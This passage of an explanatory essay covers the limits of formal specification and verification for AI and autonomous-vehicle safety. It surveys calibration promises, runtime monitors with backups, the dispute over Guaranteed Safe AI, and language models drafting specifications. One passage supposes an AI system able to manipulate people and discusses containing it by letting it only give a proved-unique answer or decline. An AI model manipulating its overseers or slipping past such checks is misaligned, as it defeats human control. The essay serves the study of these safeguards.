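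The supplier can limit the promise to a set of distributions. The earlier network outputs 0.6 for every frame, and obstacles are present in 90% of clear silhouettes and 30% of dim smudges. If silhouettes make up between 40% and 80% of the frames, the obstacle rate lies between 0.54 and 0.78, so the confidence is off by at most 0.18. If up to 5% of next winter's frames are also of a kind nobody has labelled yet, the rate could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.79, which raises the largest error only to about 0.19.

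That is a small drawback for covering the unknown, but the 5% figure is itself a forecast. Data from past winters supports it only if the next winter is similar. The promise can also change the population of frames it describes, because drivers who trust the system may start driving faster into low sun, and the camera then records frames that used to be rare.

Another option is to write the requirement as a warranty, under which the supplier pays if next winter's labelled encounters show an error above 0.1. The terms can be completely formal and settle who bears the cost of a failure, but they provide no evidence beforehand that the network will meet the requirement.

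### No complete list of faults

The requirement "the car recovers from any failure" is hard to formalise usefully. A formula that lists specific faults leaves out any that nobody thought of, while one that covers every possible fault is impossible to meet, because no car can recover from losing its brakes, engine and steering at once on a hill.

Describing faults by their effects, as self-stabilisation does, covers some unforeseen causes, but only if the model can represent their effects.

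Suppose a workshop fits tyres that are 10% larger than the originals. The car now travels farther with each turn of its wheels, so when its computer calculates a speed of 20 m/s, the true speed is 22 m/s. The shield from the earlier example calculates a stopping distance of 25 metres and starts braking 30 metres from the obstacle. But the car needs 30.25 metres, so it hits the obstacle at 2 m/s. Tyre size is not a variable in the model, so the list of faults doesn't include this one. Self-stabilisation doesn't help, because it assumes that faults stop, but the tyres distort every reading.

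A fault can have measurable effects even when its cause has not been identified. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of formal safety guarantees, recommends a monitor that compares observations with the model's predictions and switches to a backup when they diverge. Here, radar would show the gap closing by 11 metres in half a second when the model predicted 10. The monitor does not need any information about the tyres, but the fault must affect a measured quantity early enough for the backup to respond, and it must leave the backup working.

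The same defence quotes a broader objection by Tom Dietterich, that nobody can prove safety in an open world because the proof would require a perfect account of one's own uncertainty. The monitor reduces the damage from an incomplete model but does not answer this objection, because proving that it will catch every unforeseen fault would require the missing list.

### The argument from length

El-Mhamdi and colleagues give a general reason why some tasks may have no usable specification, whatever the effort. With its unstated last premise added, the argument runs as follows:

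1. A formal specification is a program that decides whether a system is acceptable.
2. For each task there is a shortest such program. Its length is the task's Kolmogorov–Solomonoff complexity.
3. For tasks such as translation, drafting email and recommending content, even the shortest program has more than a million lines.
4. People cannot write and check a specification of that length.

It follows that people cannot fully specify these tasks. El-Mhamdi and colleagues present the third premise as a conjecture, which would be very hard to prove because no general method can find the length of the shortest program, and failing to find a short program does not show that none exists. Their evidence is indirect, such as the European Union's AI Act, which takes 144 pages and is still far from formal.

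Counting shows that some tasks have no short specification. There are 65,536 black-and-white pictures of four by four pixels, so there are $2^{65{,}536}$ ways to sort them into "yes" and "no". Fewer than $2^{65{,}000}$ texts are shorter than 65,000 bits, so almost none of these sortings can be described that briefly. But nearly all the sortings are random patterns that nobody would want a network to learn.

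Useful tasks have more structure. If a detector with ten million 32-bit weights were right about every image, its 40-megabyte file would be a complete specification of "pedestrian", but nobody could confirm this by reading the file. The argument therefore depends more on the fourth premise than on the third. It also applies only to complete specifications. A partial specification can be short even for a task as complex as translation, such as a rule that a translation must keep every number from the original.

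### The dispute over guaranteed safety

In *Position: Formal Methods are the Principled Foundation of Safe AI* (2025), Singh and Chawla support formal methods on the grounds that benchmarks and bug-hunting leave developers without a clear understanding of when and why models fail. They say these methods can be used to prove properties of trained models, steer training towards those properties, and explain how the models work.

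*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, extends this idea to very capable systems. In their design, an AI's outputs take effect only after a three-part check. A world model describes what each output would cause, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the effects meet the specification or bounds the probability that they don't. Testers can't try every situation a powerful system will meet, and regulators already demand high assurance for aircraft and nuclear plants, so supporters conclude that developers of dangerous AI should have to meet a similar standard.

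Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is one of the main critiques of this plan. Its central argument has three premises:

1. A proof establishes facts about a mathematical model.
2. It guarantees a physical outcome only if the model covers everything that could change the outcome and someone has measured the starting conditions.
3. For the gravest threats, such as engineered viruses and mass deception, no such models or measurements exist or are likely soon.

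Dickson concludes that strong guarantees against these threats are unattainable in the near term. One of the critique's examples is the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers obtained a guarantee that its onboard software would run as designed, but the guarantee did not cover the landing, which a defective transistor could have ruined.

Both sides accept the first premise. The defence disputes the second, arguing that a model can be inexact as long as it allows everything that can happen in the world, a condition called sound over-approximation. For example, an engineer who assumes braking of at least 5 m/s² does not need to know the exact grip of each road. For viruses, the defence proposes checking whether any viral protein could get the virus into a human cell, instead of simulating a whole body. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies.

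Over-approximation makes the second premise much weaker but does not remove it. "Every road grips at least this well" is still a claim about the world, and it is false on black ice. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the related point that reality is partly unknown as well as complicated. A modeller can add a margin for a known uncertainty such as friction, but has no basis for choosing a margin for an effect that nobody has discovered.

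The defence includes a partial concession on the third premise. By its account, the approach suits neither chatbots, because natural language is too open, nor problems that depend on what individual people do. Power grids and supply chains are better candidates, since engineers understand them well.

That concession is awkward because the plan is meant for AI systems that might be able to manipulate people. The defence's partial solution is to accept an answer only with a proof that it is the unique correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so it can convey at most one bit of its own choosing. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked what share of economically valuable work would fit this restriction, and how anyone would over-approximate human psychology. The first question seems more important, because a safe system that can do very little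 will lose customers to an unsafe one.

The main public programme behind the plan, at the British research funding agency ARIA, has since changed direction. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* reports that by May 2026 AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on such checks had become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from training models to verification tools and made cybersecurity its first area of application. Software is also where Dickson's argument is weakest, because a program is already a mathematical object and its model can be nearly exact.

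### Three ways around the obstacle

An engineer who can't specify the component can instead specify the whole system, as in the braking requirement. Zheng and colleagues extend this idea with a design in which the perception network produces an explicit list of objects with their positions and speeds, and the safety rules refer to that list. A contract states the conditions under which the list should be reliable, such as the light and the sensor quality, and the properties it should have, including calibration. If these conditions are not met, the network must report "unknown".

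The car can then keep its distance from every listed object without a definition of "pedestrian". But someone still has to check whether the list matches the road, so part of the difficulty moves from the rule to the contract. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that such contracts are not guarantees by themselves and that the link between observations and symbols is often incomplete.

The argument from length does not apply to partial specifications. An engineer can forbid certain states without describing everything people want, or require only that a backup policy can still recover, as the shields do. But a partial specification permits anything it does not mention. For example, a car can satisfy every rule about distance by never leaving the garage.

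The remaining reply is to design systems so that engineers can verify them. No algorithm can decide every question about every program, but engineers only need proofs about the programs they choose to build. This approach works best for a system's own behaviour. An engineer can prove that a program never reads outside its memory, but proving that its ordinary requests never trigger an unknown bug in another company's server requires a model of that server.

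None of these replies provides next winter's distribution. A whole-system requirement on the probability of a collision depends on that distribution as much as a calibration requirement on the network does.

### Specifications drafted by AI

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs sooner than with models and specifications. Language models now write proofs on a large scale. In *AutoAssumption*, Sadalski, Guo and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn 89 published algorithms for running such models efficiently into proofs that the proof assistant Lean fully checked. Each proof lists its assumptions and ends in a contract that the algorithm meets.

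One group of these algorithms performs speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several words and a large model accepts or replaces them. The contract requires each output to have exactly the probability that the large model alone would give it. The proofs established this for eight published methods, five of which had claimed it without proof. The proofs do not cover how much time a method saves, which Sadalski and colleagues measured instead.

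A second group of algorithms discards stored data to save memory, and users mainly want the answers to stay good. This requirement was also tested on a benchmark rather than proved, and the best new algorithm scored 75.7, compared with 74.1 for the best published one. For each group, a language model proposed the formal problem that every algorithm had to be proved to solve. Lean can confirm that an algorithm solves the stated problem, but it can't confirm that the problem was worth solving.

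Language models also translate requirements from English into logic. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying agents' plans, found that the resulting formulas are usually well formed but much less often match the meaning of the English. It warns of false assurance, since a verifier can correctly prove a formula that misstates the requirement.

*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) describes a tool that looks for such errors in the requirements for a dialysis machine. A language model translates the same sentence five times, and a solver checks whether the formulas are equivalent. For a requirement that gave a temperature range of 33 to 40 °C, one formula included both limits, one excluded both, and one included only 40. The solver returned 33 °C as a value on which the formulas disagreed. The tool flagged 12 of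 64 requirements in this way. The language model reworded them until all five translations agreed, and the tool then showed the new wording to the user.

Agreement shows that the model reads a sentence consistently, but not that it reads the sentence as the doctors meant it. All 64 formulas also survived translation into English and back, but a consistent misreading could pass both tests.

Another of the tool's findings shows that formulas can match each sentence of the requirements and still miss their purpose. One requirement covered what the machine must do if the pressure in a vein falls below a limit. Another was that the pressure must stay at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit. The formulas make the first requirement redundant, because the pressure can never fall below the limit if the machine meets the second. But engineers install alarms for when a machine fails to do what it should.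 Hall and Eiers treat redundancy as a reason for an engineer to look again, and deleting the first requirement because the solver marked it redundant could remove the response to a failure.

Zheng and colleagues likewise want language models to draft specifications but not to validate them. They list checks that each draft should pass, including correct syntax, consistent types and the absence of contradictions. A computer can perform those checks, but tracing a formula back to what people wanted takes someone who knows what that was. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, proposes that the verifier check the answer while a human checks the question. Ammann expects this human work to matter more as AI produces more of the proofs, because trust then rests on the specifications and assumptions.

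AI can make that work easier by turning formulas into concrete cases. A doctor who can't read logic can still say whether a temperature of exactly 33 °C is acceptable. The method works only when two drafts disagree or a consequence surprises somebody. If every draft of the braking requirement leaves out the size of the tyres, comparing them will not reveal the omission.
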